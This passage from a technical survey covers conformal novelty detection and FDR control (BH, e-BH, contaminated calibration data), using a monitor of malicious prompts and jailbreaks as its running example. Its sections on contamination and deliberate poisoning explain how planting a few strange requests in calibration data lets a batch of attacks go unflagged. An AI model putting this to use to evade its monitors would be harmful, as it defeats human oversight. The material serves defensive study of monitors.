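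In this example, the labels make a known kind of jailbreak easier to detect and a new kind of attack harder to detect. A new jailbreak of the known kind has u₀ = 0.05 and u₁ = 0.5, so r = 0.1. About 2.5 calibration requests have a ratio of 0.1 or less, all from the group of 50, so the p-value falls from 0.05 to about 0.0035. An attack of the new kind outscores all familiar requests on the first detector, so u₀ = 0.001, but it looks nothing like past jailbreaks, so u₁ = 0.005 and r = 0.2. About five calibration requests have a ratio of 0.2 or less, so the p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.006.

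Liang and colleagues derive a rough condition for when the combination helps. In large samples, and under some further assumptions, the combination finds at least as many novelties as u₀ alone if the average u₁ of familiar inputs is below about 1/ln(k + 1). With k = 50 calibration novelties, this limit is about 0.25. An operator can check the average on familiar data, but the derivation assumes that future novelties resemble the labelled ones, so passing the check does not guarantee that the combination will help with new kinds of novelty.

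### Choosing among detectors

Running many detectors and keeping the one that flags the most inputs can raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose ten detectors give independent random scores, and each raises an alarm in 10 percent of batches that contain only familiar inputs. At least one of them will raise an alarm in 65 percent of these batches. Liang and colleagues tried this kind of selection with up to 100 models and found severely inflated false-alarm rates.

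Using the data to choose a detector preserves the conformal guarantee if the choice, like the score, stays the same when the new input is swapped with a calibration input. Liang and colleagues meet this condition by choosing the detector with the largest gap between the median score of the labelled novelties and the median score of the familiar calibration inputs and the new input together. Their method can also reverse the scores of a detector that scores novelties lower than familiar inputs.

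Without labelled novelties, Marandon and colleagues choose a detector by a trial run. They set aside part of the training data as a temporary calibration set and treat the whole pool as the test batch. The detector that flags the most points in the trial is then applied to the real problem. They recommend including a simple score among the candidates to protect against overfitting. The extra split can also reduce power. Choosing a neural network's settings this way raised power from 0.52 to 0.74 on the intrusion data but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.76 on the credit card data.

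### Using all the available data

Data splitting is a problem when familiar examples are scarce. In *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency*, Huo, Wu and colleagues (2025) present ECOT, a framework that can use every familiar input for both training and calibration. Its most general form retrains the score for every ordering of the n calibration inputs and one test input, which is impossible in practice because there are (n + 1)! orderings.

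Symmetry removes the need for retraining. If one score function treats all calibration and test inputs alike, ordinary conformal p-values and BH are enough to control the FDR. FDR control requires conditional calibration when each test input has its own score function, symmetric only between that input and the calibration set.

One version, ECOT-bi, trains a classifier to separate labelled novelties from a pool of all familiar inputs and the test batch. Every familiar input can also be used for calibration, because the classifier trains on familiar and test inputs in the same way. ECOT-oc adapts the integrative method to use all the familiar data. For each test input, ECOT-as moves that input into the calibration set and picks, from several methods, the one that would flag the most inputs.

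Huo and colleagues compared these methods using 400 familiar inputs, 100 labelled novelties and test batches of 1,000 with 50 novelties. At an FDR target of 0.1, the average FDR never exceeded 0.09. The power was:

| Dataset | One-class | AdaDetect | Integrative | Two-class, split data | ECOT-bi | ECOT-as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.210 | 0.729 | 0.710 |
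| Satellite | 0.230 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.572 | 0.862 | 0.865 |
| Shuttle | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Forest cover | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Mammography | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The resolution of the p-values probably explains part of the difference. If a method divides 400 familiar inputs evenly, it has 200 for calibration, and BH must flag either at least 50 inputs or none. Using all 400 for calibration lowers this minimum to 25. AdaDetect, which found 99 percent of the novelties in the larger shuttle experiment, found none here. It also had a harder task, because it did not use the labelled novelties.

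The labelled and test novelties came from the same source, which favours ECOT-bi. If the test batch contains a new kind of novelty, those inputs are in the pool the classifier learns to score low, and no labelled example counteracts this. One-class scores also did better in simulations where novelties differed from familiar inputs mainly in how widely they varied. ECOT-as stayed close to the best method in both settings.

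### Using time, place or group

Novelties often cluster, as when network attacks concentrate at certain hours. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses such patterns to favour inputs from times, places or groups where novelties seem common. Giving test inputs different weights breaks the exchangeability of the whole pool, so the paper's method, SCQ, compares inputs in pairs.

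SCQ needs m familiar inputs in addition to the training and calibration sets, and pairs one with each test input. It computes conformal p-values for both members of a pair and divides them by the same weight, which is larger where novelties seem more common. The method can learn the weights from the test batch, provided that swapping the members of a pair does not change them. If the test input is familiar, each member is equally likely to have the smaller value. The cases where the partner has the smaller value therefore show how many false alarms to expect. At a cut-off t, the estimated FDP is

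(1 + number of pairs where the partner is smaller and at most t) / (number of pairs where the test input is smaller and at most t).

SCQ uses the largest cut-off at which this estimate is at most α, and flags the test inputs counted in the denominator. If the denominator counts 40 test inputs and the numerator counts three partners, the estimate is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1. Sun and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most α. Since the numerator is at least 1, at α = 0.1 the method flags either no inputs or at least ten, and a larger calibration set cannot lower this minimum.

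The main version of the theorem assumes that all familiar inputs have the same distribution, which would fail for bicycle rentals at different hours. A weaker condition is enough, namely that each familiar test input is exchangeable with its own partner, given the other data. An operator could therefore draw each partner from the same hour as its test input.

Sun and colleagues also choose among detectors without using labelled novelties. They warn that these may differ from the novelties in the test batch and lead to a poor choice. For each detector, their procedure sorts pairs into likely novelties and likely familiar inputs, without using information about which member of a pair is the test input. In the first group, it treats the smaller value as the test input's. In the second, it picks either value with equal probability. It then counts how many inputs SCQ would flag and keeps the detector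 with the highest count. Swapping the members of a pair does not change the distribution of these counts, so the choice preserves FDR control.

### Comparing the methods

The FDR limits below hold on average over calibration sets. Methods that learn from the test batch cannot score any input until the whole batch has arrived.

| Method | Data besides familiar inputs | FDR guarantee | Main cost | When a one-class score may do better |
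|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class classifier, split data | Labelled novelties | π₀α with BH | One training run | Few labelled novelties, or new kinds of novelty |
| AdaDetect | Test batch | π₀α with BH | A new classifier for each batch | Novelties are rare in the batch |
| Integrative p-values | Labelled novelties | π₀α with conditional calibration | Two detectors and a recalibration for each test input | Uninformative labels, or new kinds of novelty |
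| ECOT-bi | Test batch and labelled novelties | π₀α with BH | A new classifier for each batch | New kinds of novelty, or differences mainly in spread |
| ECOT-as | Test batch and labelled novelties | π₀α with conditional calibration | Several detectors for each batch | None of the candidate methods suits the data |
| SCQ | Time, place or group of each test input | α with its own cut-off rule | m additional familiar inputs | Fewer than about 1/α detectable novelties, or uninformative weights |

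## E-values and the e-BH procedure

The random split between training and calibration data makes the set of flagged inputs unstable. Repeating the analysis over many splits would reduce this instability, but the average of several valid p-values is not generally a valid p-value. Twice the average is valid, but these combined p-values may lack the positive dependence across inputs that BH requires. Full conformal p-values may also lack it if each test input has its own score function. E-values avoid both problems because an average of e-values is always an e-value, and the e-value version of BH controls the false discovery rate under any dependence.

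### Evidence as a bet

An e-value is a non-negative statistic E whose expected value is at most 1 when the input is familiar. It can be read as the payoff of a 1-unit bet against familiarity. If the input is familiar, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payoff is evidence of novelty. By Markov's inequality, a familiar input has E ≥ 1/α with probability at most α. Flagging a single input when E ≥ 20 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent.

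If E is an e-value, then 1/E is a valid p-value, though often a conservative one. Wang and Ramdas (2020) point out in *False discovery rate control with e-values* that e-values are often easier to construct than p-values, because a p-value requires knowing a statistic's whole distribution, while an e-value requires only a bound on its mean.

### The procedure and its proof

Wang and Ramdas's e-BH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and writes e₍ₖ₎ for the k-th. It finds the largest k for which

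e₍ₖ₎ ≥ m/(αk),

calls it k̂, and flags the k̂ inputs with the largest e-values. This is the same as running BH on the p-values 1/e.

The proof takes only a few lines. Every flagged input has an e-value of at least m/(αk̂), so 1/k̂ ≤ αeⱼ/m. Each false alarm adds 1/k̂ to the FDP, and therefore

FDP ≤ Σ αeⱼ/m, summed over all the familiar inputs in the batch.

Each of the π₀m familiar inputs has an expected e-value of at most 1, so taking expectations gives FDR ≤ π₀α. This holds however the e-values depend on each other, because the number of flags drops out before we take the expectation, and the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. The proof of BH had to deal with the dependence between a p-value and the number of flags.

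The last step still gives FDR ≤ α if some familiar inputs have expected e-values above 1, as long as the expected e-values of all the familiar inputs sum to at most m. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) calls statistics that meet this weaker condition relaxed e-values. If the expected e-values are at most 1.05 instead of 1, Wang and Ramdas's bound rises only from α to 1.05α, and they know of no comparably simple result for BH.

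### Conformal e-values

A conformal e-value starts from the counting form of BH. For a level a fixed in advance, let T be the lowest calibration or test score at which the estimated FDP is at most a. A test input that scores below T gets an e-value of 0. One that scores T or more gets

e = (n + 1) / (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ T).

To show that this is valid, we pool a familiar test input j with the n calibration inputs. Let T* be the threshold we would get if we always counted j as one flag and replaced the "one plus" count of calibration scores with the number of pooled scores at or above the threshold. T* does not depend on which member of the pool is j, and it equals T whenever j reaches either threshold. If r members of the pool reach T*, input j is one of them with probability r/(n + 1), and its e-value is then (n + 1)/r. The expected e-value is therefore 1, or 0 if no member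 reaches T*.

The search for T has to include calibration scores. With one test input, n = 99 and a = 0.2, a search over test scores alone would give e = 1/p whenever p ≤ 0.2, and the expected value of e would be about 3.6.

In the earlier worked example, n = 99, m = 10 and α = 0.2. If a = 0.18, T is the fourth-highest test score. Six calibration scores are at least as high, so four inputs get an e-value of 100/7 ≈ 14.3 and the other six get 0. To flag four inputs, e-BH requires e-values of at least 10/(0.2 × 4) = 12.5, so it flags these four. If a = 0.2, T drops to the seventh-highest calibration score, and the four e-values are 100/8 = 12.5, which exactly meets the threshold.

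BH flagged the same four inputs, and for a single split with a = α the two procedures always agree. If R test inputs and A calibration inputs reach T, the condition on the estimated FDP is

m(1 + A) / ((n + 1)R) ≤ α,

which rearranges to (n + 1)/(1 + A) ≥ m/(αR). The R inputs therefore meet the e-BH cut-off, and all the others have e-values of 0.

### Averaging over random splits

*Derandomized Novelty Detection with FDR Control via Conformal E-values* describes how to combine results from several splits. The operator repeats the split, training and calibration, averages each test input's e-values across the repetitions, and applies e-BH to the averages. The repetitions can use different random starting points for training or different kinds of detector. The paper proves that the averages meet the relaxed condition, so the FDR is at most α.

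The level a matters more here than for one split. Suppose an operator runs ten splits in the example above with a = α = 0.2. Nine splits flag the same four inputs, each with an e-value of 12.5. The tenth flags only three of them, each with an e-value of 100/6 ≈ 16.7. The averages are about 12.9 for those three and 11.25 for the fourth. To flag all four, e-BH needs each average to be at least 12.5, and to flag only the three, it needs each of theirs to be at least 16.7. Neither condition holds, so e-BH flags nothing, even though every split flagged at least three inputs.

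A lower a can let e-BH flag an input that some splits miss. If the splits flag the same inputs at a = 0.1, all the e-values double, the lowest of the four averages is 22.5, and e-BH flags all four. With a = α/2, an input needs to be flagged in only about half of the splits, but the test in each split is stricter.

The operator can also give more weight to splits whose detectors separate the data better, provided the weights do not depend on which of the pooled inputs are test inputs. In one version, the operator guesses the number of novelties, selects that many of the highest pooled scores, and weights the split by a t-statistic comparing their mean with the mean of the remaining scores.

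In the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data, averaging was effective at removing random variation from the results and sometimes increased power. But Lee and colleagues, who average over 20 splits in their own comparisons, note that the method typically loses power because every split that misses an input adds a zero to that input's average. The loss depends on how consistently the splits agree, and an operator looking for weak novelties can expect to miss some.

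### Full-conformal novelty detection

Lee and colleagues avoid the split by using all n familiar inputs for both training and calibration. They divide the test inputs into blocks and train a separate score function for each block. Training may use all the data, but the resulting score function must not depend on the order of the inputs in the pool of familiar data and that block. Each test input then gets a conformal e-value based on its own block's scores, and e-BH combines these e-values.

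With a single block, all test inputs share one score function. BH on the full conformal p-values then flags the same inputs as e-BH and controls the FDR. One training run is enough, but the novelties in the batch contaminate the training data. A leave-one-out version, which scores each input with a detector that did not train on it, needs n + m runs.

The other main version gives each test input its own block. The detector for an input can train on the familiar data alone, or also use the rest of the batch as unlabelled examples, as AdaDetect does. This version takes m training runs for each kind of detector, or m(n + 2) with leave-one-out scoring. For 999 familiar requests and a batch of 1,000, leave-one-out scoring takes about a million runs, though shortcuts exist for some detectors.

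Separate blocks also let the operator choose a detector for each test input. For input j, the selection procedure has three steps:

1. Pool j with the familiar inputs and score them all with each candidate detector.
2. For each detector, treat the n lowest pooled scores as calibration scores, and the highest one and the rest of the batch as test scores.
3. Count how many inputs the detector would flag in this trial problem, and choose the detector with the highest count or combine the scores of the best few.

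The choice does not depend on which member of the pool is j, so the e-value remains valid. If j is a novelty, setting aside the highest score prevents j from raising the calibration scores in the trial.

BH can fail after this kind of selection. Lee and colleagues give an example with three familiar reference inputs, two familiar test inputs and a target of 50 percent. With one shared score, the FDR would be exactly 50 percent. But each test input in the example uses one of two scores, depending on the other test input. If the test inputs have the two lowest of the five values, both switch to the second score, which lowers each p-value from 1 to 0.5, and BH flags them. Each p-value is still valid on its own, but BH now raises a false alarm in 12 of the 20 equally likely rankings of the two test inputs, so the FDR is 60 percent.

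### The boost by conditional calibration

Conditional calibration can raise some e-values without raising their expected value under the null hypothesis. If input j is familiar, each of the n + 1 members of its pool is equally likely to be the test input. The operator can therefore swap each member into j's place, recompute the e-value and take the exact average over all the swaps. Any other set of values for these swaps with the same or a lower average also gives a valid e-value, so the operator can reduce the values that don't contribute to a flag and increase others enough to produce one.

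Lee and colleagues construct a case with n = 30, m = 10 and α = 10/31, where each input is a pair of numbers. Familiar inputs are (0, 0) with probability 90 percent and (2, 0) otherwise, and the three novelties are all (2, 1). The score is the first number only. Suppose four reference inputs and none of the familiar test inputs are (2, 0). Each novelty then has an e-value of 31/5 = 6.2, but e-BH can flag three inputs only if each has an e-value of at least 31/3 ≈ 10.3. In the pool of 31, five members would receive 6.2 and the others 0, for an average of 1. The boosted version gives 31 to the one member whose second number is 1 and 0 to the others. The average is still 1, but each novelty now has an e-value of 31, so e-BH flags all three.

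In about 28 percent of datasets drawn this way, BH flags nothing and the boosted procedure finds all three novelties. This comparison overstates the advantage of e-values, because the boost uses the second number and BH does not. BH would always have found the three novelties if the score had been the second number.

The boosted procedure always flags everything that plain e-BH flags. It has nothing to redistribute if all the e-values in the pool are 0, which is common when BH flags nothing. In the example, Lee and colleagues therefore change the rule for T so that some e-values stay positive in such batches.

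### Simulations and malicious prompts

In one set of simulations, Lee and colleagues used 150 reference inputs with 50 features and batches of 50 or 200. Novelties made up 20 or 40 percent of each batch and were more spread out than familiar inputs. At α = 0.1, the one-block method had more power than the split methods and AdaDetect at every signal strength. The size of the calibration set probably explains part of this. For a batch of 200, if BH flags anything, it must flag at least 14 inputs when all 150 reference inputs are used for calibration, and at least 27 when half of the reference inputs go to training. With 1,000 reference inputs and batches of 1,000, the split methods did much better, but the one-block method still had the most power.

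The experiment on malicious prompts used a public collection of labelled prompts. Each run drew 2,000 benign prompts as reference data and a test batch of 100, of which 20 were malicious. The 12 candidate detectors each paired one of three embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers) with an isolation forest of 50, 100, 200 or 400 trees. For each test prompt, Lee and colleagues combined the scores of the three candidates that did best in the trial problem, then applied the boost. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times at each of four targets, from 0.1 to 0.4.

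The FDR stayed below every target. Power was close to that of the one-block method with its best single detector, which Lee and colleagues could identify only afterwards from the labels. It was generally higher than that of the split methods, even when each of those used its best detector, chosen in the same way. Coarse p-values cannot explain much of this difference, because even a split that kept only 500 prompts for calibration would let BH flag two prompts together at α = 0.1. The automatic choice of detector seems to have worked well, but the conditions were favourable. A fifth of each batch was malicious, and all the benign prompts came from the same collection, so the reference data matched the benign test prompts.

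### Lower power and the replies

The main objection to e-BH is that it finds fewer novelties than BH. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) acknowledges that its FDR is often far below the target, which reduces its power. The loss can be severe if the operator converts p-values to e-values. One valid conversion is e = 1/√p − 1. A request that outscores all 999 of the monitor's calibration requests has p = 0.001 and therefore e ≈ 30.6. At α = 0.1, BH can flag ten such requests in a batch of 1,000. To flag ten, e-BH requires each to have an e-value of at least 1,000. An e-value of 30.6 is enough only if e-BH can flag at least 327 requests together.

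This weakness comes from the e-values rather than from e-BH. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) notes that any procedure that controls the FDR is equivalent to e-BH with suitable e-values. With a single split, conformal e-values lose no power because they are nonzero only above the cut-off. Conditional calibration recovers power in some other cases.

A second reply is to improve e-BH itself. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, propose closed e-BH, which may flag a set R if every subset S of the batch satisfies

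average e-value in S ≥ (share of R that lies in S) / α.

One of these subsets contains exactly the familiar inputs. For that subset, the share of R that lies in S is the FDP, so the FDP is at most α times an average with expected value at most 1. The FDR is therefore at most α under any dependence. Closed e-BH always flags at least as many inputs as e-BH, and fast algorithms avoid checking every subset.

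In the ten-split example with a = 0.2, closed e-BH flags all four inputs that e-BH lost. The average e-value in the whole batch is 5, which meets the requirement of 1/0.2 = 5. The subset containing the fourth input and the six inputs with e-values of 0 has an average of 11.25/7 ≈ 1.6, above its requirement of 0.25/0.2 = 1.25. The other subsets also pass. With a single split, however, closed e-BH cannot add flags. Every input that BH leaves unflagged then has an e-value of 0, so the subset containing only that input fails.

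*A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) uses the same theory to construct a closed version of BH that flags everything BH flags and sometimes more. It is valid under PRDS, so it can use ordinary split conformal p-values.

### Choosing the level after seeing the data

Raising α until BH flags something invalidates its guarantee, but e-values allow a limited form of this. Dividing the inequality in the e-BH proof by α gives

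FDP/α ≤ (1/m) Σ eⱼ, summed over the familiar inputs.

The right-hand side does not depend on α, so the expected value of FDP/α̂ is still at most π₀ however an analyst chooses the level α̂ after looking at the e-values.

In the ten-split example, the analyst could raise the level from 0.2 to 0.223, at which e-BH flags all four inputs, and report 0.223. If a batch contains only familiar inputs, an analyst who keeps raising the level will eventually flag at least one of them if any e-value is positive. But the probability of flagging any at a reported level of 0.1 or less is at most 10 percent.

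*Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) describes this kind of freedom as post-hoc choice "in a specific sense". The guarantee limits the average ratio of the FDP to the reported level, which does not imply that the FDR is below the average reported level. The e-values must also stay fixed. Recomputing conformal e-values with a = α̂ only reruns BH at a new level. With one split and a fixed a, raising α̂ above a adds no flags, because the remaining e-values are all 0. The freedom is therefore more useful with averaged e-values. An analyst who wants a limit on the FDP in the current batch can instead use the simultaneous bounds of *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, which need only p-values.

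### When p-values are still the better choice

When the whole batch shares one split and one score function, BH on conformal p-values gives the same flags as e-BH and is simpler. Storey's correction and Goeman's closed BH can then add power without e-values, and the same p-values also work with the calibration-conditional adjustments. Wang and Ramdas note that e-BH typically has no more power than BH when the only available e-values are converted p-values. They recommend e-BH when the only available p-values are inverted e-values, because e-BH needs no correction for dependence.

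The choice is less clear when each test input has its own score function. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, BH kept the FDR within its target despite having no proven guarantee in this setting, and it found slightly more novelties than boosted e-BH when 20 percent of the inputs were novel. With a single novelty in a batch of 15, boosted e-BH had more power at moderate and high signal strengths. An operator who needs a proven FDR guarantee for such scores can use e-BH, or p-values with conditional calibration and random pruning, though the pruning makes the flags partly random again. E-values are also an option when the operator weights the familiar data to correct for a known shift, since weighted p-values may not satisfy PRDS.

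## Calibration sets that contain novelties

The guarantees described so far require every calibration input to be familiar. Operators usually take these inputs from past records that nobody has fully checked. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give the example of a bank whose reference transactions are mostly legitimate but include a few unnoticed frauds. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) points out that clean data are rare because operators don't know the anomalies in advance.

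Checking the 9,999 calibration requests that let the monitor flag a single novelty would take a reviewer about 167 hours at one minute each.

A contaminant is a novelty that is in the calibration set by mistake, such as a request for help with malware that the operator meant to exclude.

### The effect on false alarms

Suppose 20 of the monitor's 999 calibration requests are contaminants, which leaves n₀ = 979 familiar ones. At α = 0.05, the monitor flags a request if at most 49 calibration scores equal or exceed the request's score.

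If all 20 contaminants score higher than every familiar request, they always take up 20 of those 49 places. The monitor then flags a familiar request only if it ranks in the top 30 of 980 familiar requests, so the false-alarm rate falls to 30/980, or 3.1 percent. If all 20 score lower than every familiar request, they take up none of the places. The monitor then flags a familiar request if it ranks in the top 50 of 980, so the rate rises only to 50/980, or 5.1 percent.

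The second case is the worst possible. Let F be the number of familiar calibration scores at least as high as the new request's score. Contaminants can only add to this count, so

p ≥ (1 + F)/(n + 1) = p₀ × (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1),

where p₀ = (1 + F)/(n₀ + 1) is the p-value that the familiar calibration requests would give on their own. If p ≤ α, then p₀ is at most α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1). Since p₀ is a valid p-value,

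false-alarm rate ≤ α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1).

With 5 percent contamination, this ceiling is about 1.05α. It holds for any contaminant scores, provided the operator trained the score on separate data. The same factor applies to BH. Multiplying every p-value by (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1) makes them all valid, and they remain PRDS conditional on the contaminants' scores, so the FDR is at most π₀α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1). In the example, a target of 10 percent keeps the FDR at or below 10.2 percent.

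Bashari and colleagues prove a sharper bound that depends on where the contaminants score. If n₁ is the number of contaminants and H is the expected share of them that score above the monitor's threshold, then

false-alarm rate ≤ α − (H − α) × n₁/(n₀ + 1).

Contamination can therefore raise the rate above α only if H is below α, that is, if the detector does worse on the contaminants than random flagging would. In Bashari and colleagues' experiments on nine datasets, contamination consistently lowered the false-alarm rate.

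Contamination can also raise the error rate above its target. In *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, Wang (2026) simulated conformal prediction, which relies on the same ranking, with a fifth of the calibration data contaminated. The contaminants had unusually small prediction errors and so received low scores. The error rate was 12.9 percent against a target of 10 percent, which matches the ceiling of about 12.5 percent to within sampling error.

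### How contaminants hide novelties

The larger problem is missed novelties. At α = 0.02, the monitor flags a request only if at most 19 calibration scores are at least as high as the request's. If the 20 contaminants outscore every familiar request, a novelty that scores below all 20 has p ≥ 21/1,000 = 0.021, so the monitor misses it even if it scores higher than every familiar request. The false-alarm rate in this example is zero, so the monitor would look excellent if tested only on familiar traffic.

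A few contaminants are enough to make BH miss a group of novelties. If c contaminants outscore every novelty in the group, each novelty has a p-value of at least (c + 1)/(n + 1). The smallest group that BH can flag then grows from m/(α(n + 1)) to (c + 1)m/(α(n + 1)). For a batch of 1,000 requests at α = 0.1, it grows from 10 to 210 when c = 20.

Past contaminants and future novelties often come from the same source, so contaminants in the calibration set can make later novelties of the same kind harder to detect. Suppose a batch contains 50 novelties from the same source as the 20 contaminants, and all 70 outscore every familiar request. BH at α = 0.1 would flag all 50 with a clean calibration set, but with the contaminated set it flags nothing in about 97 percent of batches.

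An operator who calibrates on unscreened traffic may miss even more novel requests. If the calibration set and the batch contain the same mix of familiar and novel requests, every new request is exchangeable with the calibration requests, whether it is novel or not. The rule p ≤ 0.01 then flags at most 1 percent of all traffic. If 5 percent of requests are novel, it can catch at most a fifth of them. BH at α = 0.1 flags nothing in at least 90 percent of batches, however good the detector is.

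Particle physicists face the same problem when they calibrate on collisions outside the mass range where they are looking for a new particle, because some of the signal can leak into this reference data. In a simulation, Araz and Spannowsky (2026, *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*) found that 5 percent contamination lowered the false-alarm rate at α = 0.05 to about 0.9 percent. They conclude that the method "fails safe".

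That description is reasonable if a false discovery is the error to avoid, but misleading for a monitor whose misses may let attacks through. Araz and Spannowsky call the effect "a modest, bounded power loss", but in the example at α = 0.02 the monitor missed every novelty that scored below the contaminants. They also warn that the false-alarm rate can exceed α if the contaminants are adversarial, score low or enter the training data. If the training and calibration data are separate, the ceiling limits this excess. At α = 0.05 with 5 percent contamination, the rate is at most about 5.3 percent.

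### Why deleting suspicious inputs is worse

Deleting the calibration inputs with the highest scores removes unusual familiar inputs along with the contaminants, so new familiar inputs of the same kind look stranger than they are.

Suppose the operator's 999 calibration requests are all familiar, but the operator suspects contamination and deletes the 20 with the highest scores. At α = 0.01, the monitor now flags any request that scores above the ninth-highest remaining score, which was originally the 29th-highest, so the false-alarm rate is 2.9 percent. If the set had contained 20 contaminants, leaving them in could have raised the rate to at most 1.02 percent.

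The damage to the FDR is far greater. After the deletion, a familiar request gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/980, with probability 2.1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. In a batch of 1,000 familiar requests, about 21 will get this p-value, and BH at α = 0.1 flags them all if there are at least 11. BH therefore raises false alarms in more than 95 percent of batches that contain no novelties, instead of at most 10 percent.

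*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Chandra, Navneet and colleagues, 2026) deletes the top 2 percent of calibration scores without using labels. It proves that the false-alarm rate is at most α + 0.04 if no more than 2 percent of the data are contaminated. For α = 0.01, the bound is 0.05, five times the intended rate. The extra 0.04 is much larger than the p-value cut-offs that FDR procedures typically use, so the bound is too weak to establish FDR control for p-values computed from the trimmed calibration set.

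Deletion can work if the operator selects inputs by a second measure that is unrelated to the detector's score among familiar inputs. If ε is the original share of contaminants, and the operator keeps a fraction a of familiar inputs and b of contaminants, the remaining share is

εb / ((1 − ε)a + εb).

This is much smaller than ε only if b is much smaller than a. In Wang's simulation, the second measure identified nearly all the contaminants, and deletion reduced the error rate from 12.9 to 10.5 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for clean data. But in a test on census records, with Californians as the familiar group and residents of three other states as contaminants, common anomaly detectors kept about 95 percent of both groups, so deletion had almost no effect. Wang shows that contaminated data alone generally cannot determine the true error rate, so certifying the result requires independent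 information, such as a clean, labelled sample.

### Using labels where they matter

Label-Trim, the method that Bashari and colleagues propose, asks a reviewer to check only the most suspicious calibration inputs:

1. Score the whole calibration set.
2. Label the highest-scoring inputs, as many as the budget allows.
3. Remove those that are novelties and keep those that are familiar.
4. Compute conformal p-values from the remaining set.

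The method keeps every familiar input, however unusual, so it avoids the bias of blind deletion. Bashari and colleagues prove approximate control of the false-alarm rate when the budget is at most α(n + 1) labels, which is 50 for the monitor at α = 0.05. The ceiling derived above also applies, for any budget. Removing contaminants leaves F unchanged and shrinks the calibration set, so a request with p ≤ α must still have p₀ ≤ α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1).

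They tested the method on photographs of animals and vehicles, with six other image collections as sources of novelties. The calibration set had 3,000 images, 5 percent of them contaminants, and the budget was 50 labels. At α = 0.01, the averages were:

| Calibration set | False-alarm rate | Power relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, left as it is | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Top 5% deleted without labels | 3.6% | 4.16 |
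| Label-Trim | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| All contaminants removed (ideal) | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Familiar images among 50 labelled at random | 0% | 0 |

Blind deletion caught the most novelties because its false-alarm rate was more than three times the permitted rate. Label-Trim came close to the ideal while labelling only a third as many images as there were contaminants, because at α = 0.01 only the highest-scoring contaminants affect decisions. It used 50 labels, more than the 30 that the theorem allows here, but the ceiling still guaranteed a false-alarm rate of at most 1.05 percent. Labelling 50 random images was useless, because a calibration set that small cannot produce a p-value as low as 0.01.

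The detector was weak, which the relative figures don't show. When the novelties were pictures of textures, its power rose from about 12 percent to 21 percent, and the ideal was 22 percent.

Label-Trim also depends on accurate labels. If the monitor's reviewer mistakes ten familiar but unusual requests for novelties and removes them from a clean calibration set, the false-alarm rate at α = 0.01 rises to 1.9 percent.

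An operator may instead have a small clean set and a large contaminated one. In *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025) delete suspicious inputs from the large set without using labels, and keep the small set as a safeguard. Their rule flags an input if the clean set alone justifies a flag at level α, or if the pooled data justify one at α and the clean set justifies one at a looser level, α + ε. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α + ε, whatever the large set contains. With 49 clean requests and α = ε = 0.01, a request is flagged only if it outscores all 49 and passes the pooled test, and the false-alarm rate is at most 2 percent. For batches, the method controls the family-wise error rate instead of the FDR.

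### Contaminated training data

Novelties in the training data do not affect the limit on false alarms if the calibration data are separate and clean, but they can reduce power. In a nearest-neighbour detector, for example, one contaminant in the training set gives every similar novelty a close neighbour, and therefore a low score. *IMPACT* (2026) describes the same problem in time-series detectors, which learn to treat anomalies that resemble the contaminants as normal.

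The size of the loss depends on the detector and the data. In *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026), contamination lowered AUROC by 11 points for a nearest-neighbour detector, by 17 points for the related local outlier factor method, and by far less for an isolation forest. *ContraLog* (2026) reports that its detector for computer logs performed fairly well with 2 percent contamination, but at 5 percent its F1 score, which combines precision and power, fell to 62 percent. A spam detector in *Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel* (2025) kept an AUROC above 0.95 with up to 5 percent contamination.

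AdaDetect can even rank novelties below familiar inputs, because its classifier learns to distinguish the pool of calibration and test inputs from the training set. If novelties make up 5 percent of the training set but only 3 percent of the pool, an ideal classifier gives them lower scores than familiar inputs.

### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker can hide novelties by getting a few strange requests into the calibration set. Suppose the attacker sends 50 similar attack requests in one batch. BH at α = 0.1 would flag them together if each had a p-value of at most 0.005. If five of the 999 calibration requests are stranger than the attacks, every attack's p-value is at least 0.006, and BH will almost certainly miss all 50. The five requests can be harmless, so a reviewer may accept them as familiar.

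Causing false alarms by adding requests is much harder. The ceiling holds even if the attacker has seen the rest of the calibration set before choosing what to add. An attacker who can alter the stored data has more influence, and could raise the monitor's false-alarm rate at α = 0.01 to 3 percent by replacing the 20 highest-scoring familiar requests with ordinary ones.

Existing defences mostly concern conformal prediction sets. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) gives guarantees against poisoned calibration data, but assumes that the attacker wants the sets to miss the correct answer, which corresponds to causing false alarms in novelty detection. An attacker who wants to hide novelties has the opposite aim, which corresponds to enlarging the prediction sets. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) also covers poisoned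 training data. This threat matters for industrial control systems, where *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) warns that attack samples inserted into normal training data can weaken a detector's boundary.

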